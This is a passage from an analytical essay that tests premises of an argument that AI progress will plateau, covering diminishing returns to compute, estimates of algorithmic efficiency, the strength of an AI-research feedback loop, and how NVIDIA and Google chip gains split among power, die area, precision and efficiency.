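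The comparison describes efficiency fairly but is less convincing as a forecast. A constant that falls by a factor of three every year is also falling exponentially, and while that decline continues, it can make a new step on the curve possible every couple of years. Ord's point is strongest if both the decline and the growth in spending stop.

Ord has applied the same argument to two methods that developers added after "reasoning" models became prominent in 2024. One lets the model work longer on each question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Across various models and benchmarks, he found that scores commonly rise from 20% to 80% when this reasoning compute grows 100-fold, although some plateau below 80%. A rise from 20% to 80% is a fourfold improvement in the odds of success for each tenfold increase in compute. Unlike training, which the developer pays for once, longer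 reasoning costs money on every question.

The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord used charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, to estimate that increasing reinforcement learning compute about 10,000-fold gives the same gain as increasing reasoning compute 100-fold. Early gains were feasible because developers started with very little reinforcement learning, and they can scale up from such a low base only once.

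Both concerns have reasonable replies. Developers can train a model on the best long answers so that it later reaches them with less reasoning, which replaces a recurring cost with a one-time cost. One estimate is that the cost of running a model of fixed quality also falls about threefold a year, excluding savings from cheaper hardware. At that rate, a 100-fold cost increase would be offset in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues note that the scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so Ord had to work from a few charts. They add that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good practice problems. Ord's estimate may therefore describe an early and clumsy version of the method.

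In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argues that the link between compute and capability has become unreliable. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, she ranks Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, above Falcon 180B, which came out in September 2023 and has 22 times as many parameters.

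The difference in size overstates the difference in compute. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so by the 6 × N × D rule it used about a fifth of the compute despite being a twenty-second of the size. Gwern regards such models as a consequence of the Chinchilla result, which showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, a technique called distillation, which requires someone to have built the large model first. A small new model that outperforms an older large one may still do worse than a new large one.

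If Hooker is right, however, the S-curve argument is weaker. Capability would depend less on computing power, so a plateau in chips would do less to stop AI progress.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Small models overtake older large ones because algorithms and data improve. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement by how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to get a result that would have taken three times as much a year earlier. On the ECI slope above, a tripling adds about 7 points, compared with about 10 from a year's growth in compute.

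Published estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2024 estimate of 3 times for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from raw text, and estimates of 3.5 and 10 times for the whole training process. The paper behind the ECI gives about 6 times, with a wide range. In December 2025, Aaron Scher estimated "catch-up" progress at 16 to 60 times a year. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after a model has reached it.

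The disagreement is partly about what to count. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is possible and can distil the leader's model. A high catch-up rate means that an existing ability quickly becomes cheap, which affects how it spreads, but the next new ability may still need a huge training run. Estimates based on benchmarks also include gains from better data and post-training, which estimates based on pretraining error partly miss.

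*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, argues that the usual figures for training are misleading. Its author, who says he has never trained a language model, relies heavily on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer (the design nearly all language models have used since about 2018), changes to the core learning method produced less than a tenfold gain between 2018 and 2026, or about 30% a year.

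His main objection to the threefold estimate is that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with scale. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 model sizes and 10N times as efficient at 2025 sizes. A developer who switched to it in 2018 and then only added compute would appear to have made another tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025, even though the algorithm had not changed.

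He also suspects that an estimate of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, involves double counting. A company might use 60% of its chips' peak computing power, then buy more chips and see utilisation fall to 40% because the connections between them become a bottleneck. If its engineers bring utilisation back to 60%, they improve efficiency 1.5-fold on the new machines, but anyone who has already counted the extra chips at 60% utilisation will count that gain twice.

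Some efficiency gains have hard limits. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and precision can't go below one bit per number. The tenfold gain from using current chips better, which Dan Fu describes in his reply to Dettmers, is also limited. It would be valuable, but engineers could achieve most of it only once.

The post ends with a check on a real system, GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post includes a rough guess that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. Excluding hardware, that is a 100-fold gain in seven years, or not quite 2 times a year. This is a single comparison at a scale far below today's largest models, where the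 gains may be larger.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Better algorithms may not be enough to keep AI improving if chips stall, because their benefits seem to depend partly on hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale but 2.5 times at the scale of the largest models. Much of the benefit of new algorithms therefore went to developers who were also adding compute.

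Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 100 or 1,000 adds nothing more, because there isn't enough compute to exploit it. If T also rises to 100, an A of 100 yields a capability of 10,000. If AI worked this way, a plateau in compute would soon bring a plateau in capability, even if researchers kept improving their algorithms.

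The economists also suggest a more hopeful reading of the same data. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit huge training runs because they had the compute for them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested this idea at the frontier, because compute there has never stopped growing for long.

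Research also needs compute. The economists cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work. A company with a fixed stock of chips could shift some from training to experiments, but it could not expand both. So a slowdown in chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too. The published estimates don't establish by how much, and premise 4 depends heavily on the size of this effect.

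### AI systems that speed up AI research

The most ambitious reply to diminishing returns is that AI will do the research. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, better models would find better algorithms, which would produce still better models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly.

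Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop must be. Suppose that algorithms become 1% more efficient. Models become more capable, which raises the effective amount of research, which improves algorithms again. If the round trip brings back more than another 1%, progress keeps accelerating even with no growth in researchers or chips. If it brings back less, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration dies out. The strength of the loop is the product of three responses, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

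return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. Greater efficiency raises capability by the 6.5 ECI points mentioned above. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

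The economists have only a rough estimate of the loop's actual strength. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 ECI points since February 2025. That works out to 9% per point and a loop strength of about 0.56. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, those gains would imply a loop strength of only 0.14 to 0.28, so the loop would have to become roughly 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself.

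Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reached a similar conclusion in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. His most concrete evidence is OpenAI's record of research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length hardly changed over the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at a task length of three hours.

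Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate. The OpenAI figures also cover only work that models do without help. A model that needs a correction every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time, and the loop depends on the time saved, whether or not the model works alone.

AI agents that do AI research can also run into diminishing returns. METR paid for AI agents to search for ways to train a small language model faster, and compared them with human contributors, whose labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but mostly stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars per run. The newsletter essay *Lossy self-improvement* describes a more general version of this problem, in which more of the work is wasted or repeated as developers add agents and compute.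 Ord adds that growth can run away to infinity only if the time needed for each round of self-improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero.

The loop could still become stronger later. Gains in AI capability probably help research more than they used to, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their own calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial and extended acceleration.

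Later evidence suggests that some acceleration has already begun. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later Noahpinion post, quotes a METR report based on Anthropic's unpublished data. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began at Anthropic in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The post cautions that outsiders cannot check the data and that the report uses Anthropic's own capability index. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse reports second-hand that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, TheZvi describes forecasters who moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier after the METR report.

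Even if the pace of progress doubled, the feedback loop might not be able to sustain itself. At a strength of 0.56, an initial 1% gain in efficiency brings another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A loop well below the threshold can therefore more than double the effect of developers' outside input while still depending on that input to continue. This amplification partly offsets diminishing returns, but it also means that a slowdown in the supply of chips would slow progress more than it did before.

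## Whether chip gains now come from more power and bigger chips

Published specifications allow a direct test of premise 3, because chip makers disclose their chips' speed and usually their power draw. The premise stems from a change in the mid-2000s, when shrinking transistors stopped saving enough energy to offset the growing number of them on each chip.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law counts transistors and has no term for energy. The matching rule for energy is Dennard scaling, from a 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM. It starts from the energy a transistor uses each time it switches:

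energy per switch ∝ C × V²

C is the capacitance, the charge that the transistor and its wiring hold per volt, and V is the supply voltage. The electrical power is this energy times the number of switches per second.

Dennard's recipe was to shrink every dimension and the voltage to about 70%. Capacitance (C) then falls to 0.7 of its previous value and the square of the voltage (V²) to about 0.5, so each switching operation takes about a third of the energy. The smaller transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast, so it draws about half the power. It takes up half the area too, so twice as many fit in the same space. The new chip can therefore perform 2.8 times as many switching operations per second for the same power.

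The recipe failed because supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To run at a lower supply voltage, it must also turn on at a lower voltage, and lowering that threshold by a tenth of a volt raises the leakage roughly tenfold. By the mid-2000s the leakage had become too high, and supply voltages levelled off at around one volt.

With V fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch only to 0.7 times its previous value. Twice as many transistors then draw 1.4 times the power at the old speed, and double the power at 1.4 times the speed. Shrinking still improves energy efficiency, but by about 1.4 times per shrink instead of nearly three times.

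The real saving may be even smaller. Foundries, the companies that manufacture chips, claim that each new process cuts electrical power per transistor by 20 to 30%. In *It's Getting Hot In Here*, an editorial from the time of the H100's launch in 2022, the chip analyst Linley Gwennap argues that this leaves out the wires, which get narrower and so resist current more. The extra resistance, according to Gwennap, cancels most or all of the saving in a typical processor. If a designer doubles the number of transistors, the chip draws 50% more power with a 25% saving per transistor, and twice as much with no saving.

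Gwennap concludes that designers who want more performance have to "use the extra transistors and let their customers worry about cooling". The industry once regarded 300 watts as the upper limit for a high-end chip. By the time he wrote, some AI chips, network switches and server processors used well over that, and one start-up was planning a processor of up to 950 watts.

Others in the industry agree that chips are drawing more power. Henri Richard, who runs the American arm of the Japanese foundry Rapidus, remembers when 150 watts seemed too much. He told Fierce Electronics that "we just can't have 3 kilowatt chips" (*Power-hungry AI chips face a reckoning, as chipmakers promise ‘efficiency’*). His company hopes to sell a more advanced manufacturing process, so he has a reason to call the present trend unsustainable. The computer architect John Hennessy notes in his lecture slides *Hurdles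 on the road to AGI* (2026) that FLOP/s is the easiest feature of a chip to keep scaling and that FLOP/s per watt lags behind it.

None of them puts a number on how much of the gain comes from extra watts.

### Splitting each generation's gain

Two identities make the measurement possible:

- FLOP/s = watts × FLOP per joule
- FLOP/s = die area × FLOP/s per mm²

Both are true by definition. Suppose a new chip has eight times the computing power of the old one and draws twice the watts. Its energy efficiency must then have risen fourfold. Eight is three doublings, and the watts supplied one of them, so they account for a third of the gain. For ratios that aren't whole doublings, logarithms do the same job:

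share from watts = log(ratio of watts) / log(ratio of FLOP/s)

The share from die area is calculated the same way. The two identities split the same gain in different ways, so adding a chip's share from watts to its share from area does not give a meaningful total.

The comparison also needs a fixed precision, here 16-bit, and has to exclude sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's 2020 version doubled the advertised speed if two of every four numbers were zero, but programmers mostly ignored it because forcing half of a model's numbers to zero made the model less accurate. Advertised figures often include sparsity. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), charts the A100 at 1,248 trillion operations per second, its 8-bit speed with sparsity. Its 16-bit speed without sparsity is a quarter of that.

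In the table, one TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. The B200 is the liquid-cooled version used in NVIDIA's GB200 systems. Each of the last two chips has two dies of about 800 mm² each, and the table gives their combined area.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit TFLOP/s | Watts | Silicon area (mm²) | TFLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 815 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 826 | 0.78 |
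| H100 | 2022 | 1,000 | 700 | 814 | 1.43 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2.08 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 1,800–2,300 | 1,600 | 1.74–2.22 |

The speed figure for Rubin comes from NVIDIA, but the company has not disclosed the chip's power draw, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. The range of wattages comes from *Vera Rubin*, by the industry analysts Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), which describes two standard power settings that a customer can choose between in software.

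| Step | Gain in computing power | Share from watts | Share from energy efficiency | Share from area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.5× | 31% | 69% | 1% |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 48% | 52% | −1% |
| H100 to B200 | 2.5× | 59% | 41% | 74% |
| B200 to Rubin, 1,800 W | 1.6× | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| B200 to Rubin, 2,300 W | 1.6× | 138% | −38% | 0% |

The share of performance gains that comes from higher power draw has risen with every generation. Up to the H100, energy efficiency contributed more than power draw, so premise 3 would have been false in 2022. It only just became roughly true with the B200. NVIDIA also sells a slower, 1,000-watt B200 with about 2,250 TFLOP/s, for which the share is 44%. From the V100 to the faster B200, performance rose 20-fold, as power draw rose fourfold and energy efficiency fivefold.

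Rubin looks like strong evidence for the premise. At its higher setting, it performs fewer 16-bit operations per joule than the B200, so the share of the gain attributed to added power exceeds 100%. But the comparison puts Rubin at a disadvantage in two ways.

The last few hundred watts supplied to a chip add the least performance. A chip near its top speed needs a higher voltage to go any faster, so its power draw rises roughly with the cube of its speed, and running 5% faster takes about 16% more power. Chu and colleagues report that the 2,300-watt setting raises the power draw of a rack of Rubin chips by 20% and its performance by well under 20%. Some large customers run their GPUs below the maximum for this reason. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per GPU. That allowance also has to cover the other processors, the network and the cooling, so NVIDIA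 evidently doesn't expect the GPUs to run at 2,300 watts all the time.

NVIDIA also did not design Rubin for 16-bit work. It doubled the width of the chip's matrix units for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but left the 16-bit width unchanged. Part of Rubin's power budget goes to much faster memory and links to other chips, which a count of 16-bit operations doesn't measure.

### Bigger chips and denser ones

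The "bigger chips" half of premise 3 is true of only one generation. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 858 mm² in a single exposure (the reticle limit), and the V100 was already close to that. The next two chips were the same size, so area contributed nothing to their gains. With the B200, NVIDIA joined two dies of nearly the maximum size in one package, and doubling the silicon accounts for about three-quarters of that generation's gain. Rubin also has two dies. According to HWCooling, NVIDIA had planned a version with four but reportedly dropped it because of technical problems.

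Chips also began growing decades ago. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, covered 12 mm², so chips had grown almost 70-fold in area by the time they reached the limit on die size.

The B200 has two dies in one package, which is close to being two chips, and buyers could already get more computing power by buying two H100s. Two H100s provide 2,000 TFLOP/s and draw 1,400 watts, while one B200 provides 2,500 TFLOP/s and draws 1,200 watts. The B200 therefore brought 25% more computing power for 14% less electricity, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the 2.5-fold gain over a single H100.

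The B200 draws more power than the H100 only because it has more silicon. It uses 0.75 watts per square millimetre, less than the H100's 0.86. Rubin uses between 1.1 and 1.4 watts per square millimetre, so its cooling has to remove more heat from the same area.

Smaller transistors remain the largest source of gains in computing power per chip. The V100 has 21 billion transistors and the Rubin GPU, according to NVIDIA, has 336 billion. This 16-fold increase comes from doubling the chip area and packing transistors eight times as densely. Each transistor also contributes twice as many 16-bit operations per second as it did in 2017. The 32-fold gain in computing power from the V100 to Rubin is therefore 2 × 8 × 2, and density accounts for 60% of it on a logarithmic scale. Density has doubled about every three years, which is slower than the two years of Moore's law but far from stopping. The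 improvement has also become less even, as Hennessy shows that the memory built into processors (SRAM) is shrinking more slowly than the circuits that calculate.

This is consistent with the finding about watts. Since the end of Dennard scaling, denser transistors have made a chip faster only if it also gets the electricity to run them. But a V100 supplied with 700 watts would not match an H100. The split by watts measures how much electricity the gain required, while the split by transistors measures the design changes that produced it.

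### Google's chips

NVIDIA is not the only company whose chips have followed this path. Hennessy's slides list the 16-bit computing power of five generations of Google's TPU:

| TPU | 16-bit TFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 46 | 600 | High-bandwidth memory |
| v3 | 123 | 900 | Water cooling |
| v4 | 275 | 1,228 | Optical links |
| v5p | 459 | 2,765 | Larger network switch |
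| v7 | 2,300 | 7,370 | Chiplets, 8-bit numbers |

Computing power per chip rose 50-fold from Google's TPU v2 to v7 over about eight years, or a little over 60% a year. Google has published power limits of 280 watts for v2 and 450 for v3. Between those two versions, computing power rose 2.7-fold and electrical power 1.6-fold, so the increase in electrical power accounts for 48% of the gain, the same share as from NVIDIA's A100 to its H100. Google switched to water cooling with v3, several years before NVIDIA's customers had to.

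The largest step, from v5p to v7, is fivefold at a fixed precision. It coincides with Google's move to chiplets, separate pieces of silicon that work as one chip, which NVIDIA also used to get past the reticle limit. Google has not published comparable watts for v7, so we can't break the gain down any further. We can tell from the TPU figures that Google also turned to more electricity and more silicon, but not whether these now supply most of its gains.

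### How much of the headline gain is fewer bits

The advertised gains are far larger than those in the tables above because the numbers they are based on have become less precise. NVIDIA's K20X of 2012 and its successor, the M40, worked with 32-bit numbers. The P100 introduced fast 16-bit arithmetic in 2016. NVIDIA then added fast arithmetic for 8-bit integers in 2018, 8-bit floating-point numbers with the H100 in 2022, and 4-bit numbers with the B200 in 2024.

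Using fewer bits per number helps because the multiplication circuit gets much smaller and each number takes less memory and less time to move. A 32-bit multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 16-bit one uses 1.1, according to figures that Hennessy reproduces. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed.

The next table repeats the comparison at the lowest precision in general use on each chip, again without sparsity. It excludes the A100's 4-bit integer mode, which NVIDIA dropped from the H100.

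| Chip | Lowest precision | TFLOP/s | Gain over previous chip | Same gain at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 125 | | |
| A100 | 8-bit | 624 | 5.0× | 2.5× |
| H100 | 8-bit | 2,000 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| B200 | 4-bit | 10,000 | 5.0× | 2.5× |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 3.5× | 1.6× |

The performance gain from the V100 to the B200 is 80-fold if we count the move to fewer bits, and 20-fold if we don't. The 80-fold gain splits almost evenly into a factor of four from more watts, four from fewer bits and five from better energy efficiency at a fixed precision. The first two face obvious limits. For example, engineers can halve 4 bits only twice more before reaching a single bit.

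Rubin's extra gain has a different source, since both it and the B200 go down to 4 bits. Chu and colleagues break the 3.5-fold increase into 1.4 times as many processing blocks, matrix units twice as wide and a clock that runs 1.25 times as fast. At 4 bits, Rubin performs 1.8 times as many operations per joule as the B200 even at 2,300 watts, where higher power accounts for about half of the gain. At 1,800 watts, it would account for about a third. Whether Rubin supports premise 3 therefore depends on the precision its users need. NVIDIA has bet that most training and inference will move to 8 and 4 bits.

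NVIDIA has also cut back on capabilities that AI developers do not need. HWCooling points out that Rubin is slower than the four-year-old H100 generation at the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing. Using that chip space for AI instead improves AI performance, but designers can remove the same circuits only once.

### Dally's thousandfold gain

In a 2023 conference talk, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally explained how the speed of a single GPU at AI inference had risen about a thousandfold in ten years. He credited the gain to four sources:

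- Shorter number formats brought a factor of 16.
- Complex instructions brought 12.5.
- Better manufacturing, from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one, brought 2.5.
- Sparsity brought 2.

These factors multiply to exactly 1,000. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, Merritt points out that little of the gain came from manufacturing, which used to supply most of the improvement in processors.

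The factor for instructions comes from spreading a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the arithmetic energy. A tensor core instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers and does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead. This cuts the overhead to about a quarter of the arithmetic energy, a saving that is available only once.

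By late 2024 Dally had extended the chart to the B200, showing a 5,000-fold gain in performance over 12 years. He raised the factor for number formats to 32 and the factor for manufacturing to 3, and added a factor of 2 for die size. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold on the same slides, so electrical power rose only fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in power accounts for 16% of the performance gain and larger dies account for about 8%.

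Over the whole period, more power and bigger chips contributed only a small part of the gains. Dally's chart favors NVIDIA because it compares 32-bit operations in 2012 with 4-bit operations in 2024 and counts the full benefit of sparsity. His factors also overlap, since tensor cores use transistors that only better manufacturing could provide. But the contrast with the recent 16-bit figures is too large for these problems to explain. Early in the period, NVIDIA's engineers could make huge savings by changing number formats and instructions. As they used these up, a larger share of the gains had to come from more power and bigger chips.

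Dally is optimistic and expects about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. That is much smaller than the 1,250-fold gain of the previous 12 years, but he also expects a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient models.

### Whether GPUs peaked around 2018

Dettmers makes a stronger claim than premise 3. He argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that manufacturers have since added one-off features that run out quickly. He lists 16-bit precision, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips beside the processor), a unit for moving blocks of data, then 8-bit and finally 4-bit precision. He thinks the list is now complete. His research compared number formats, and he expects any further change to trade speed against memory use.

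The dates do not quite fit his argument, because half of the features on his list arrived before the supposed peak. The P100 had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and the V100 had tensor cores in 2017.

Comparing chips at 16-bit precision tests the claim while excluding gains from lower precision. The H100 has eight times the V100's computing power, so if price-performance had not improved, the H100 would have to cost at least eight times as much. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the H100's launch price as $34,000, so the V100 would have had to cost $4,250 or less. But the older P100 cost $5,700, and each flagship has cost more than the one before. Even if the V100 had cost only $5,700, price-performance would have risen by a third between the V100 and the H100. If the V100 had cost $10,000, it would have risen about 2.4-fold in five years.

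Epoch AI calculates that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, a figure that must be based on the H100's 8-bit speed. At 16 bits the gain is about eightfold, and much of it came from tensor cores. In an earlier summary of its hardware database, Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations per second had grown by only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and lower precision providing the rest of the improvement. Dettmers is right that special features produced a large part of the improvement.

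But price-performance has kept rising. Epoch AI puts its long-run doubling time at about 2.5 years and finds that the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, continues the pattern. Epoch AI also tracks how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips bought, and estimates that this grew 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. The series is measured in bit-operations, normally the number of operations multiplied by the bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same, so falling precision should explain little of this growth.

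Epoch AI reports that price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A forecaster in mid-2024 could easily have mistaken the gap between two chip generations for a plateau, as the Step And Wait model would predict.

Energy efficiency has also kept rising, though published estimates of the rate differ. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which is consistent with the 40% in its title. The later overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean about 29% a year. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found a doubling time of three years. NVIDIA's flagships at 16 bits fit the three-year figure best, since the fivefold gain from the V100 to the B200 took seven years. Rubin's gain is below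 even that rate at 16 bits but above it at 4 bits.

Dettmers has a stronger case on precision. Epoch AI agrees that designers have already captured most of the easy gains and sees little or no room below 4 bits. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin can also work with 3-bit numbers, which it looks up in a programmable table of values. Going from 4 bits to 3 saves a quarter of the memory, compared with half for each earlier step, which halved the number of bits. Hennessy similarly considers the "easy gains" from specialised chips in general "largely harvested", and he calls for developing new algorithms, models and chip designs together.

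Dettmers's objection that memory can't keep up has some basis, since moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. In the figures Hennessy uses, fetching a number from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, over a thousand times as much as a 16-bit multiplication.

Yet memory has improved a lot since the H100, which could read 3 terabytes per second according to Dally. Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes per second according to NVIDIA's specifications, or 6.4 times as much. Its 4-bit numbers are also half the length of the H100's 8-bit ones, so its memory can deliver 12.8 times as many numbers per second. Peak speed rose 17.5-fold over the same two generations, so memory has fallen behind by a factor of about 1.4. On tasks limited by memory, that gap will waste some of the extra FLOP/s, but far from all of them.

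Epoch AI also finds that energy efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips draws roughly as many watts as it used to. This supports Chau's view that speed per watt and speed per dollar are unlikely to diverge much. A developer who spends the same amount on each new generation therefore gets more computing power for roughly the same electricity, even though each chip draws far more. Total electricity use rises mainly because developers keep spending more.

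## How far computing capacity can still grow

Premise 4 is that the gains from more electrical power and more silicon will run out and that nothing will replace them. A single chip faces physical limits, and some are close. But developers train a model on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once, so computing capacity can keep growing after chips stop improving, as long as someone pays for more chips and finds the electricity to run them.

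### Physical limits of a chip

The reticle limit applies only to a single die, and designers can put more dies in a package as long as they can connect the dies, power them and remove the heat. But larger packages don't make silicon cheaper. Foundries make chips on round wafers 300 mm across, each with room for fewer than 90 dies of 800 mm². A package with four dies instead of two would be twice as fast, but each wafer would yield half as many packages.

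Shrinking transistors used to make computing cheaper because the price of each one fell. Asterisk cites an industry estimate that this price stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since. If so, later gains in price-performance must have come from using each transistor better, for example through tensor cores and lower precision.

The same article gives two reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking around 2030. First, heat will randomly flip a transistor that switches with too little energy, and a 2015 estimate puts the shortest workable gate (the part that turns the current on and off) at 4 to 5 nanometres. Second, foundries print circuits with light, and Paolo Gargini, who chairs the semiconductor industry's planning body, predicted that this method would reach its limit around 2029.

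Asterisk then gives rough estimates, made in 2023, of the gains from technologies that might take over from shrinking transistors. Stacking transistors in layers could raise their density at least tenfold by 2030, and more specialised chips could bring up to another tenfold gain. Switches that use light or other physical effects could bring a gain of 5 to 1,000 times, or never work at scale. Stacked and specialised chips are already on the market, and AI chips have already used up part of the gain from specialisation.

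Heat limits how far stacking can go. A Rubin GPU gives off 1.1 to 1.4 watts per square millimetre, so two such layers in the same footprint would give off 2.2 to 2.8, and one layer would have to lose its heat through the other. Heat is worst for memory, which loses stored data faster when hot and so has to refresh it more often, producing more heat. Cooling a whole rack, or cabinet of chips, is easier but requires extensive plumbing. NVIDIA's planned Rubin Ultra racks draw 600 kilowatts each. If the cooling water warms by 10°C, about 14 litres must flow through each rack every second to carry that heat away.

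The time needed to fetch data affects training and inference very differently. Rubin's memory can deliver about 38 trillion 4-bit numbers per second, while its arithmetic units can perform 35,000 trillion operations per second, so the chip must perform about 900 operations for each number it fetches to stay busy. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, or n operations per number. Training uses tables with thousands of rows, so it can keep the chip busy. However, the chip has room for only part of each table at a time, and doubling the operations per fetched number takes about four times as much on-chip memory. Dettmers says on-chip memory already takes up almost all of a chip's area.

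Inference performs far fewer operations on each number a chip reads. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads every parameter it needs and performs only two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. It would have to serve about 450 users at once to reach 900 operations per parameter. It also has to fetch the stored data for each user's conversation, which it can't share among users. For this reason, Dettmers thinks large models are cheap to run only for companies with a great many customers.

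Hardware has little room left to lower numerical precision, but developers don't yet use the lowest precision everywhere. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model from 2026, stores most of its parameters as 4-bit numbers but keeps 8 bits for attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. Moving all 8-bit work to 4 bits would at most double its speed.

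Physics limits how energy-efficient conventional transistors can become. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule for this ceiling, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. The calculation starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and adds up the minimum energy for switching transistors, charging the wires between them and replacing leaked current.

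Rubin performs 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ such operations per joule, depending on its power setting, so the ceiling is still 240 to 310 times higher. The gap has not really widened since 2023; its size depends on which advertised speed one starts from. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, a 240-fold gain would take 16 years, and if it doubled every three years, the same gain would take 24. The estimate of the ceiling is highly uncertain and leaves out the energy for fetching data from separate memory chips, and engineers may never reach it. Still, it doesn't support the idea that energy efficiency has already reached a physical limit.

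### Dettmers's forecast and Fu's reply

In December 2025, Dettmers forecast one or perhaps two more years of scaling. He thinks the remaining improvements lie in how the chips in a rack or data centre work together, and that engineers will exhaust these in 2026 or 2027. He also expects faster memory, and cheaper chips through better packaging, but nothing beyond that. He argues that once better GPUs no longer offset the rising cost of scaling, further steps soon become physically infeasible.

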